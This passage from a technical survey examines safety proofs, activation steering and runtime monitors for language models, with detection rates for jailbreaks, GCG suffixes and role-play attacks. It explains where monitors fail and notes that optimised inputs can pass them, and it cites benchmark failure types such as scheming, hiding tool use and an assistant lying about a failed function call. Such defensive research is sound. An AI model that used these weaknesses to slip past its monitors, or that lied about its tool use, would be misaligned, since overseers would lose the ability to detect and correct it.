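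Counting prompts doesn't settle the question either. At least 10^4,096 reachable activations are needed for every point in a 4,096-dimensional ball of radius 1 to be within 0.1 of one. Llama has more 802-token prompts than that. Real activations are probably much too concentrated to fill the ball evenly, but showing this would require measuring them.

A steered activation can also remain inside a fitted region. A difference of means is a weighted sum of sampled activations, so it lies in their span. Adding any multiple of it to another activation in the span produces a result that is also in the span. A guarantee over that subspace would therefore cover the steered activation, even though no prompt produces it. AlphaSteer, however, fits its subspace to harmless prompts alone, so the refusal vector may lie outside it.

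### When the defender causes the exit

Developers who steer a model for safety can push its activations out of the region where another safety guarantee holds. Suppose a developer adds a refusal vector at layer 12 and uses a learned barrier at layer 20. If she trained the barrier on the unsteered model, the steered activations at layer 20 may be unlike any in the barrier's training data. She would have to collect new activations with the steering on, much as Belrose and colleagues did when they fitted erasers one layer at a time.

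The same steering strength can also have very different effects on different models. Mishra and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 for the persona vector on Qwen, as its developers recommended, but reduced it to 1 on Llama and Gemma because 2 produced garbage. Such differences may arise partly because activations vary greatly in size. At the layers where Castillo and colleagues steered, the typical length of an activation was 13 in SmolLM3-3B and about 7,400 in Mancelle-3B. A vector of length 20 would overwhelm a typical activation in SmolLM3-3B but hardly change one in Mancelle-3B.

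### Steering that stays near ordinary activations

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) chooses the steering strength separately for each activation. The method uses prompts on which the model shows the desired behaviour and prompts on which it does not. It reduces the dimension of the activations with principal component analysis, then computes the mean and covariance of the first group. It applies the strongest steering that keeps the activation within a fixed Mahalanobis distance ε of this group, where ε is set so that 95% of the group's own activations fall within it.

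After rescaling the reduced activations so that the group has its centre at 0 and equal variance in every direction, let x be the current activation and u the steering vector. The method looks for the largest α with

‖x + αu‖² ≤ ε².

This is a quadratic inequality in α, so the quadratic formula solves it, which takes little compute at each token. If no α satisfies the inequality, the method uses the α that brings the activation closest to the group.

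For example, let ε = 2.5 and u = (1, 0). An activation at (−4, 1) gets α ≈ 6.3 and ends up at (2.3, 1), on the limit. An activation at (−4, 3) cannot get within the limit by moving along u, so it gets α = 4 and ends up at (0, 3). Despite its name, the method therefore doesn't guarantee that activations end up in the distribution.

When the method does reach the region, it places every activation on the edge, where only 5% of the group's own activations are as far out or further. Each steered activation is plausible individually, but together they are distributed very differently from the original group. The limit also ignores the directions that principal component analysis discarded. If the steering vector lies mostly in those directions, u is short and α becomes large, so the activation can move a long way in directions the method doesn't measure.

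Vogels and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, including spam detection, multiple-choice knowledge questions and safety-related behaviours such as refusal. They compared it with MERA, which sets the steering strength according to a linear probe's predicted error, and with steering at a fixed strength. The table shows each method's average steering performance, where higher is better.

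| Model | In-Distribution Steering | MERA | Fixed strength (1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

In-Distribution Steering has the highest average on five of the six models, though its lead over MERA is sometimes tiny. Vogels and colleagues also report that it gave the best compromise between steering performance and plausible text. Its results for refusal alone are less consistent. On Gemma-2 9B, it scored 0.75 and MERA −0.20, but on Llama-3.1 8B it scored −0.19 and MERA 0.50. Adapting the steering strength to the distribution seems useful overall, but is not reliable enough to replace testing on each model and behaviour.

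A Mahalanobis limit also treats the region as an ellipsoid, which is convex and so, like a box, includes the empty middle of any loop in the data. Manifold steering avoids this by moving activations along a fitted curve, and it did better than straight steering in experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues on days of the week. But fitting a curve requires enough examples along it, and these are much easier to collect for days of the week than for all the ways a request can be harmful. A generative model trained on a large sample of activations could instead be used to move steered activations towards likely ones. This would allow more complicated shapes, but the result would depend on how well the model had learned the rarer kinds of activation.

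Staying near ordinary activations makes coherent text more likely, but it does not make the text safe. If the target group consists of prompts that the model answers, In-Distribution Steering would move a harmful request's activations towards theirs, much as a successful adversarial suffix can.

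## Checking at runtime whether an activation is inside the region

Unfamiliar text, adversarial suffixes and soft prompts can all push an activation outside the region that a proof covers. The proof can still be useful if the system detects this and takes a safe action instead of relying on the network. Cheng and colleagues based their 2019 analysis of Audi's driving network on this idea.

### Pairing a proof with a monitor

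Cheng and colleagues' two lemmas state when a proof needs no monitor: it must cover either the whole activation space or a smaller set that provably contains every possible activation. Their envelope around the training activations meets neither condition. Adding a monitor that raises a warning whenever an activation leaves the envelope still gives a statement about every input:

for every image of a road bending right, either the network does not suggest steering far left, or the monitor raises a warning.

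This guarantee holds even if an attacker chose the image, because the monitor tests the actual activation. But it depends on Cheng and colleagues' classifier recognising the bend. It also doesn't limit the number of warnings, so a monitor that raised one for every image would satisfy it. They did not report how often their monitor would raise a warning.

They could not prove the claim about steering straight on, and for some other properties they could not even attempt a proof. A classifier that used the same late layers to detect traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because the network had already discarded information that its waypoint did not depend on.

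The monitor has to check every constraint that the proof used, including the limits on differences between neighbouring neurons that Cheng and colleagues added because plain boxes were too loose. In the three-dimensional example, these limits exclude (0.9, −0.9, 0) only because of the order of the coordinates. If the engineer had listed them as (x, z, y), the neighbouring differences would be z − x and y − z, with ranges of −1 to 1 and −1.1 to 1.1, and the same point would pass. Recording the difference between every pair would remove this dependence on order, but 4,096 coordinates form about 8.4 million pairs.

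If the monitor raises warnings on harmless inputs, engineers can enlarge the region and prove the property again. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) shows how to reuse parts of the old proof. In one example, the proved outputs lie between 1 and 8, and anything between −10 and 10 is safe. If the new inputs are within 0.02 of the old region, and the output changes by at most 100 times the distance, the new outputs lie between −1 and 10, so they are safe without further work. When the proved outputs are too close to the safety limits for this argument, a solver can check whether the first few layers map the enlarged region into a set that the old proof already covers. On a one-tenth-scale vehicle, verifying the enlarged or adjusted problem took as little as 0.16% of the original time.

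### On/off patterns

An earlier monitor, from Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka's *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), records only whether each neuron in a late layer is on (above zero) or off. It stores the patterns of all correctly classified training images, separately for each class. A new image passes if its pattern differs from at least one stored pattern of the predicted class in at most γ neurons.

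The check takes time proportional to the number of neurons, but the data structure that stores the patterns can handle only about 200 neurons. That is about 5% of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 coordinates, so an engineer would have to select the most important ones. The researchers did this for a traffic-sign network, monitoring a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer, and only for the stop-sign class.

| Task | Margin γ | Images that raised an alarm | Share of alarms that were misclassifications |
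|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The digit network misclassified 1.19% of images, so the monitor caught about 69% of its errors with no margin, 37% with a margin of 1 and 16% with a margin of 2. Over the same margins, the false-alarm rate on correctly classified digits fell from 6.9% to 0.4%. The trade-off was better for traffic signs, where a margin of 3 removed 86% of the alarms but kept about three quarters of those raised on misclassified images. All these images came from the same source as the training data, so the results don't measure how well the monitor detects unfamiliar inputs.

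Multiplying a vector by any positive number doesn't change its pattern, so a proof that relied on this monitor would have to cover activations of unlimited length.

### Boxes around clusters

In *Outside the Box* (2019), Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling returned to ranges of values but used several boxes per class. They grouped each class's training activations into clusters and drew the smallest box around each cluster. A new activation passes if it lies in any box for the class the network predicts. Several boxes can leave out empty space that a single box would include, such as the middle of a loop, but an engineer then has to prove the safety property for each box.

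A box stores only two numbers per neuron, and checking it takes at most two comparisons per neuron. Checking 10,000 images of handwritten digits took about 2 seconds with boxes at four layers and 17 seconds with on/off patterns at one layer. Henzinger and colleagues also tried octagons, which add constraints on every pair of neurons. Octagons at one layer took 121 seconds, and they detected fewer unfamiliar images and raised more false alarms than boxes at four layers. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also uses boxes instead of more complex shapes, partly because they require less computation.

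Henzinger and colleagues tested detection by training image classifiers on some of the classes in a dataset and then showing them images from all the classes. Expanding the boxes to include activations from the familiar classes' test images eliminated false alarms and often barely reduced detection of unfamiliar classes. A box never rejects an activation used to build it, so the lack of false alarms is not evidence about new images. The small loss of detection suggests that the boxes could grow somewhat without including many more unfamiliar images.

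Engineers working with a small laboratory race track found that ordinary variation, such as slight changes in lighting, caused too many alarms. Cheng (2020) therefore added a margin to the envelope in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*. For each training image, he computed bounds on the monitored neurons' values when each value at an earlier layer changes by up to Δ. The envelope contains all these bounds, so an input within Δ of a training image at the earlier layer cannot raise an alarm.

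On the track, this reduced the false-alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%, while detection of darkness, ice and construction sites stayed roughly the same. At 30 camera frames per second, evenly spaced false alarms would go from about one every 5 seconds to one every 27 seconds. Some of the monitors Cheng tried had no false alarms but also gave few warnings when warnings were needed. A larger envelope also makes the safety property harder to prove.

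### How often ordinary inputs leave a box

We can estimate the false-alarm rate of a simple box without running a network. Suppose that n sampled activations and one new activation are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. In any continuous coordinate, the new value is then equally likely to have each of the n + 1 ranks. It falls outside the observed range only if it is the smallest or the largest, which has probability 2/(n + 1).

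With 10,000 sampled activations, this is about 0.02%, which seems negligible. But Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so a new ordinary activation is expected to have 4,096 × 2/10,001 ≈ 0.82 coordinates outside their ranges. If the coordinates were independent, the probability of at least one outside would be

1 − (1 − 2/10,001)^4,096 ≈ 56%.

More than half of ordinary inputs would then raise an alarm. Reducing that rate to 1% would take about 815,000 samples. Real coordinates are correlated, so the violations may be concentrated in fewer inputs, but exchangeability alone guarantees only that the alarm rate is between 0.02% and 82%. The problem is much milder in the small image networks. With 40 neurons and 6,000 training images per class, only about 0.013 coordinates per input are expected to fall outside their ranges.

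Checking neighbouring differences as well would double the expected number of violations for Llama to 1.64, so the constraints that make a proof possible also cause more false alarms.

### Calibrating the false-alarm rate

*Conformal calibration* controls the overall false-alarm rate directly, no matter how the coordinates are correlated. It uses a score s(h) that is higher for more unusual activations h. For a box, this could be the factor by which the box has to grow to contain h. The engineer fits the box on one sample, then computes the score on n further ordinary inputs. To get a false-alarm rate of at most α, she sets the threshold at the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

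If a new ordinary input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is above k, which has probability at most α. With 999 calibration inputs and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score, and a new score exceeds it with probability 10/1,000. This 1% rate is an average over possible calibration samples, and for any one sample of 999, the true rate will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

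The engineer then has to prove her safety property for the enlarged box. If the proof fails, she can use a smaller box and accept more alarms, or look for a region with a better shape.

Conformal calibration does not limit the number of missed attacks, because it uses no attack data. If s(h) were a random number unrelated to the activation, calibration would still give a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the check would catch only 1% of attacks. The limit on false alarms also fails when ordinary use changes, for instance when a service gains users who write in another language, because the new inputs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

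The calibration inputs also have to be separate from those used to fit the score. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* fits an anomaly detector to benign prompts and sets its threshold at a quantile of the scores on the same prompts. Detectors tend to score their training data as less anomalous than new data, so the real false-alarm rate may be higher than the target.

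### Distance, reconstruction and density

For the residual stream of a language model, researchers more often use a single number that measures how unusual the whole activation is. The table shows four ways to compute it and the computation each requires for Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, the model itself does roughly 8 billion multiplications per token.

| Check | An activation h passes if | Multiplications per check |
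|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) ≤ τ² | about 17 million |
| Nearest neighbours | its distance to the k-th nearest stored activation is at most τ | about 41 million for 10,000 stored activations |
| Reconstruction error | compressing and restoring h changes it by at most τ | about 8 million for a simple autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units |
| Density model | its estimated probability density is at least τ | depends on the model |

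For the Mahalanobis check, μ is the mean and Σ the covariance of the sampled activations. The engineer has to invert Σ only once, which *TrustMix* (2026) describes as negligible computation compared with training the network. *TrustMix* also found that averaging the distance over several layers worked better than using the last layer alone.

A Mahalanobis check accepts activations inside an ellipsoid, which can be very loose in any one direction. If activations are normally distributed in 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary one has a Mahalanobis distance of about 64 from the centre, and a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate is about 65.6. An ordinary activation can therefore move about 14 standard deviations in a single direction and still pass. A box fitted to 10,000 ordinary samples would reject it if that direction were one of the box's coordinates, because the samples rarely reach beyond about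 4 standard deviations along a given coordinate. A Mahalanobis check alone is therefore not enough to show that a proof over the box applies.

Many checks for language models also average the activations of all tokens first. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that an unusual text can have the same average as an ordinary one. For example, two tokens with activations of −1 and 1 have the same average as two tokens at 0.

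A nearest-neighbour check can follow a curved or broken region because it assumes no overall shape. But it has to store the sampled activations and compare each new one with them, which *ReMaD* (2026) notes can require a lot of computing resources for large datasets. With a million stored activations, an exact search would take about 4 billion multiplications, half as many as the model needs for a token. Approximate search is faster but can miss the true nearest neighbour.

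Reconstruction error comes from an *autoencoder*, a network trained to compress its input and restore it. Ideally, it restores only familiar activations accurately. *Revisiting JBShield* describes one such defence, JailDAM, which fits an autoencoder to benign inputs. According to *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of similar checks for reinforcement learning, the main weakness of this approach is that it restores some unfamiliar inputs too well. Principal component analysis has this weakness because it restores everything in the fitted subspace perfectly. In the three-dimensional example, it would accept (5, 5, 0), although no ordinary activation is nearly as large.

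This weakness doesn't matter for null-space steering, because the guarantee covers the entire subspace. Here the reconstruction error is ‖Ph‖, the length of the part of h outside the harmless subspace.

Density models estimate directly how common an activation is. Kernel density estimation places a small bump around each sampled activation and adds the bumps together, but *OOD-RL-Bench* notes that it gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. A *normalizing flow* learns a reversible map from activations to a simple distribution with a known density. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on activations. Its purposes include keeping steered activations realistic, but it could perhaps also be turned into a check.

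### Comparing the checks on the same models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared several of these checks in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. They fitted the checks to easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested them on harder questions with new names of both kinds. Each score below is the probability that a check ranks a random prompt with a Bob-like name as more unusual than a random one with an Alice-like name, averaged over tasks.

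| Check | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor (neighbour-based) | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Density from a normalizing flow | not reported | 0.581 |
| Number of active features never seen in the sample | not reported | 0.737 |

These averages are well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but a detector with such scores would make a poor alarm. If the scores of both groups were bell-shaped with equal spread, a detector at 0.762 would catch about 9% of the anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

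Scores also varied widely between tasks. Averaged over all the checks, the score on Llama was 0.93 for addition but 0.53 for judging sentiment and 0.49 for questions about city populations. Switching to another activation-based check rarely helps, because the results of the Mahalanobis and neighbour-based checks had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. Detection was usually better in an earlier version of the test that used only the names Alice and Bob, and Johnston and colleagues suspect that the checks were partly reacting to the unfamiliar name. A region check can do this because it responds to any difference from the sample, whether or not the difference matters for behaviour.

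### Unfamiliar failures and attacks

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a distance check on failures that developers might not foresee. They trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. They then fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the guard's activations on safe conversations and added a multiple of it to the guard's score. They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations exceeded it. The table shows the share of failures detected using Gemma 2 9B.

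| Failure | Guard alone | Guard with distance check |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% |

The distance check helped with every failure, most with jailbreaks, but the last three still went almost undetected. Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard's activations lose distinctions that did not matter in its training. If two conversations produce nearly the same activation, no check on that activation can separate them.

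The check also raised false alarms on 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, compared with 1% of familiar harmless ones. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the fitting data reduced the Swahili rate to 7.6% without lowering average detection.

So few examples can have a large effect because the Mahalanobis distance depends on the variance in each direction. Suppose a new group makes up a fraction f of the fitting data, and its mean was previously at distance D from the centre. Adding the group changes the squared distance of its mean from D² to about

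D² / (1 + fD²).

For example, if the new group makes up 20 of 40,000 examples, a distance of 100 falls to about 41. The check now accepts larger deviations in the direction of the new group, including those from harmful inputs. The Swahili test contained only harmless conversations, so it doesn't show whether the adjusted check would still detect harmful ones in Swahili.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) presents a detector that monitors how the last prompt token's activation changes from each layer to the next. It computes a distance for each change and combines the distances into one score before the model starts to write. Min, Pham and Sun calibrated the detector on 200 clean examples, scoring each one with a version refitted partly on the other 199. This reduces the bias from scoring an example that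 the detector was fitted on.

The method detected 92% to 100% of prompts from DAN, a family of role-play jailbreaks, across four models. It detected 65.5% of GCG suffixes on Llama-3-8B and 99% on the two best models. It also detected every text instruction injected into emails or questions about code, after separate calibration on those two tasks. Running it slowed the models by less than 0.1%.

Min and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 10%, but in their tests on models with hidden backdoors it averaged between 12.5% and 15.7%, depending on the model. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 contain GCG suffixes, and the rates for Llama apply. The check would catch 655 of the attacks and raise about 125,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 190 would be an attack. A service could not refuse that many harmless requests, but it might send the flagged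 prompts to a second check that uses more compute.

### Recognising harm and recognising the unfamiliar

A check for harmful content can use the same distances as a region check, but it tests for something different. Liu and colleagues, for example, compared an activation's distances to their benign and malicious distributions. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) also computes the distances to a safe and an unsafe group, but it flags the input if both distances exceed the same threshold.

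Suppose an activation is at distance 30 from the benign group and 40 from the malicious one, and ordinary activations lie within 10 of their own group. Comparing the two distances makes the activation look benign, but the minimum-distance rule in *AdaptiveGuard* flags it as unfamiliar. A harmful request in a familiar form may be at distance 5 from the malicious group. The comparison then identifies it as malicious, but the minimum-distance rule accepts it because it resembles known examples.

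Null-space steering uses w · Ph to estimate harm and ‖Ph‖ to check whether the activation is inside the region. BarrierSteer's barriers only estimate harm, so BarrierSteer would need a separate region check.

There is little public evidence that anyone uses region checks in a commercial language model. The tests closest to real use were in driving, on the laboratory track and in a front-car detector for motorways. Feng and colleagues name constitutional classifiers, which recognise harmful content, among the most promising current defences against jailbreaks. They argue that a region check could catch cases unlike those in such classifiers' training data. Their example is an assistant that lies about a failed function call. The guard was trained on safe conversations in which function calls always succeeded, so it accepts the lie, while the distance check flags the error as unfamiliar. In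 their measurements, however, the distance check raised detection of this kind of lie only from 0.6% to 2.7%.

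## Whether a runtime check restores the guarantee

A proof about a region and a check that activations lie in that region seem to add up to a complete safety argument. It has four premises:

1. A proof shows that some property holds for every activation in the region R.
2. The runtime check accepts an activation only if it lies in R.
3. That property is the safety property that matters.
4. When the check rejects an activation, the system has a safe and affordable fallback.

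If all four premises are true, the system is safe even on inputs that an attacker chose, because none of the premises depends on where an input comes from. However, it is difficult to find a system for which all four are true.

### Proofs about single activations

A runtime check examines one activation at a time, so it can't support a guarantee that holds only on average. For a guarantee such as LEACE's, the operator would have to monitor averages over many inputs, and would notice a problem only after the system had processed them.

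AlphaSteer's proof covers single activations, but real harmless prompts don't quite satisfy its condition that Ph = 0. An engineer can relax this condition with a runtime check that accepts only activations with ‖Ph‖ ≤ τ. Every accepted activation then receives a correction of at most λ‖LP‖τ, which is 0.3 when λ = 0.5, ‖LP‖ = 0.2 and τ = 3. Because this bound allows a small correction where the original proof allowed none, the engineer still has to show that the later layers tolerate a change of that size.

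### Exact sets and estimated distributions

A computer can decide whether an activation lies in a box, a polyhedron or a subspace with a stated tolerance, because each has a formula. Avoiding mistakes in the check is an ordinary engineering problem. The check has to read the same vector that the proof describes, at the same layer and token position and after any steering. Rounding can misplace an activation near the boundary, but the engineer can allow for this by making the accepted set slightly smaller than R.

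No formula tests whether an activation belongs to the data distribution. The question often makes no sense for a single activation, because ordinary and hostile prompts may both produce activations near the same point, at different rates. A runtime check then has to estimate from samples how typical an activation is, and the estimate can be wrong.

The engineer can avoid this by defining R as the set that her fitted check accepts. The second premise is then true by definition, but she has to prove the property for the whole set, including parts that no ordinary input reaches.

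### Detecting adversarial inputs is about as hard as classifying them

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time is ignored, detecting that someone has tampered with an input is nearly as hard as classifying the input correctly.

His detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust up to distance ε around a clean input x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. The requirement to label x correctly excludes a detector that rejects everything.

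Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust up to ε/2. The classifier first runs the detector on the altered input x̂ and, if the detector accepts x̂, returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label the detector gives that input.

Suppose the attacker moved x to x̂, a distance of at most ε/2. The search covers every input within ε/2 of x̂, including x, which the detector accepts, so it finds at least one accepted input. Any accepted input it finds is within ε of x by the triangle inequality, so the detector's label for it must be correct.

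The search would take far too long in practice, but it uses the trained detector unchanged and needs no extra data. Tramèr cites evidence that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation does. He therefore argues that a claim of robust detection at distance ε deserves as much scepticism as a claim of robust classification at ε/2.

He applied this test to 14 published detectors of altered images, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. One had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at distance 2.9 on small photographs, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at distance 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that distance. Most of the 14 evaluations used only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke some of the detectors. In general, inputs optimised against a monitor can pass it.

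A converse construction turns a classifier robust at ε/2 into a slow detector robust at ε. The ability to reject inputs therefore roughly doubles the distance a defence can handle. Mathematically certified results fit this closely. The best certified classifier in the comparison had 39% accuracy when an attacker could change each colour value by 4/255 of its range, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

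Exact region checks have the same difficulty. Suppose an exact check accepts most ordinary images, and a proof shows that the network labels every accepted image correctly, even after small alterations. The check and the network together are then a robust detector, so building them is about as hard as building a robust classifier. In practice, either the proof would fail or the check would reject too many ordinary images.

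The reduction is harder to apply to text because it assumes that small changes preserve the correct label, and changing one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. The assumption can also fail for images. One detector was claimed to work against alterations larger than the average distance from a handwritten digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

### Learning to detect from ordinary data alone

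Developers usually train a region check only on ordinary inputs, because they have no representative sample of everything unfamiliar. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies when this can work. It considers a family of accept–reject rules, such as all boxes, and a set of situations, each consisting of an ordinary distribution, an unfamiliar one, and the share α of inputs that are unfamiliar. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm, trained only on ordinary examples, approaches the error of the best rule in the family as its sample grows, at a single rate that holds for every situation in the set.

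If the distributions of ordinary and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, no algorithm can be relied on to learn a check that is nearly as accurate as the best available rule. Suppose all inputs produce the same activation and a share α of them are unfamiliar. A rule that accepts this activation is wrong on a share α of inputs, and a rule that rejects it is wrong on 1 − α. The training data are identical whether α is 0.1 or 0.9, so the algorithm makes the same choice in both cases, however much data it has. In one of them it is wrong 90% of the time, while the best rule is wrong only 10% of the time. Fang and colleagues prove that when ordinary and unfamiliar inputs can have any distributions, detection is not learnable unless all the rules in the family accept the same inputs.

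Removing the overlap between ordinary and unfamiliar activations is often not enough to prevent mistakes. Suppose each activation is a single number, which is −1 or 1 for ordinary inputs and 0 for unfamiliar ones, and each rule accepts the activations in an interval. Any interval that contains both −1 and 1 also contains 0, so every rule either accepts unfamiliar inputs or rejects some ordinary ones, and the best compromise again depends on α. The same problem arises when ordinary activations form a loop with an empty middle.

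The general theorem covers families of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. It also assumes that for every point, at least one rule rejects it, and that there is no limit on how many points a rule can accept. Boxes in 4,096 dimensions meet these conditions and have a VC dimension of 8,192.

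When ordinary inputs and the inputs to be detected do not overlap, detection is learnable with fully connected neural networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Rounding makes this number finite on a real computer, but the result is of little practical use. With a single class of ordinary inputs, and under mild conditions, learnability requires the family of detectors to contain almost every conceivable accept–reject rule. For Llama-3.1-8B, those rules would have to cover all 2^65,536 activations possible at one token.

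The theory also shows that if there are only finitely many possible ordinary distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a *compatibility* condition holds. This condition requires one rule to come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error on ordinary inputs and, at the same time, on every unfamiliar distribution under consideration. When it holds, the excess error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n for n examples. Fang and colleagues say that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ in both subject and style. But compatibility depends on the unfamiliar inputs, so ordinary data can't confirm it, and an attacker has a reason to choose inputs that violate it.

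Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such negative results too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for all cases, from non-uniform learnability, where the necessary size can vary by case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform definition. This may explain why detectors often work, but an engineer who doesn't know which case she faces may not know whether she has collected enough data.

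### A harmful input can lie inside the region

Even a perfect check establishes only the proved property. For example, a harmful request whose activation lies in AlphaSteer's protected subspace passes the check and gets little or no correction, as the proof guarantees.

One remedy is to prove a more relevant property. This is possible in driving, where proving that "the car never steers far left on a road that bends right" rules out one real hazard among many. For language models, no one has a formula for harmful text. A learned boundary such as BarrierSteer's uses a classifier instead, and the classifier can be wrong.

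Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, call a proof's assumptions *sufficient* if the system is safe whenever they hold, and *safety-relevant* if the system is rarely safe when they fail. A proof establishes that the assumptions are sufficient for the modelled system, but not that they are safety-relevant. If they are not, a monitor will raise many alarms about safe behaviour.

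### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A guarantee often depends on several assumptions holding at once. For example, the activation may have to lie in R, and a classifier may also have to recognise the road or the kind of request. Ruchkin and colleagues use a separate monitor to estimate the probability that each assumption holds. They calibrate each monitor on recorded runs, so that when it gives a probability of 0.8, the assumption holds about 80% of the time. They then combine the estimates into one confidence value.

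If two assumptions are independent, the confidences in each can be multiplied, so 0.9 and 0.8 give a confidence of 0.72 that both hold. Without independence, the probability that both hold could be as low as 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The gap is small here, but it grows as confidence falls. With two confidences of 0.5, the product is 0.25, but the assumptions might never hold together. Independence is doubtful for a language model because the same jailbreak could both move an activation outside the region and mislead a classifier.

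Small calibration errors also add up. Suppose each monitor's estimate is accurate to within 0.05 at every level of confidence, and the necessary independence conditions hold. By the theorem for products, both assumptions then hold with probability at least (x − 0.05)² when the combined confidence is x, which is about 0.72 at x = 0.9.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated vehicles with neural network controllers. One was a car that had to build up speed to climb a hill within 110 steps. The other was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, sometimes with a stuck fin. For each vehicle, one monitor tracked whether the state was in the verified range, and another tracked whether the vehicle moved as the model assumed. The ranking score in the table is the probability that a monitor's confidence is higher at a random safe moment than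 at a random unsafe one. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the frequency of safe outcomes.

| Monitor | Car: ranking score | Car: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: ranking score | Underwater vehicle: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.699 | 0.285 | 0.796 | 0.111 |
| Movement only | 0.674 | 0.241 | 0.659 | 0.239 |
| Product | 0.784 | 0.129 | 0.821 | 0.107 |
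| Weighted average | 0.742 | 0.223 | 0.807 | 0.188 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.129 | 0.829 | 0.079 |

Multiplying the two monitors' outputs predicted safety better than either monitor alone. Logistic regression did about as well, but it needs recordings from both monitors at once. The assumptions were also relevant to safety, because when they failed, the car succeeded only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle only 6%.

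For a safety argument, however, overconfidence matters more than average error. When the researchers grouped the product's predictions by confidence, the worst group's confidence exceeded the actual frequency of safe outcomes by about 0.18 for both vehicles. Penalising overconfidence during calibration solved this for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car, where one monitor became less cautious at confidences above 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors as an early warning, not as the final check on safety.

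### The statistical guarantee that remains

Since proofs rarely cover every premise, a developer may want to measure the failure rate of the whole system. Bensalem and colleagues define the failure rate as the total probability of the inputs on which the network fails, using an *operational profile* that gives the probability of each input in actual use. Their definition matches one in an industrial safety standard. For a monitored network, one can count only the failures on inputs that the check accepts.

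Suppose a tester fixes the check's threshold, then draws n independent inputs from the profile and finds no accepted failures. If the true rate of such failures were ε, this would happen with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so she can rule out rates above roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million, each of which someone has to judge correctly.

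A proof can make this testing more efficient. In Cheng and colleagues' driving example, the main uncertainty left by the proof and the exact envelope is how often the classifier misses a bend. A tester can concentrate on estimating that rate instead of looking for every kind of failure.

Confidence composition and failure rates both depend on the profile, so neither applies when an attacker chooses the inputs. The developer could include known attacks in the profile, but this would only estimate the system's performance against those attacks.

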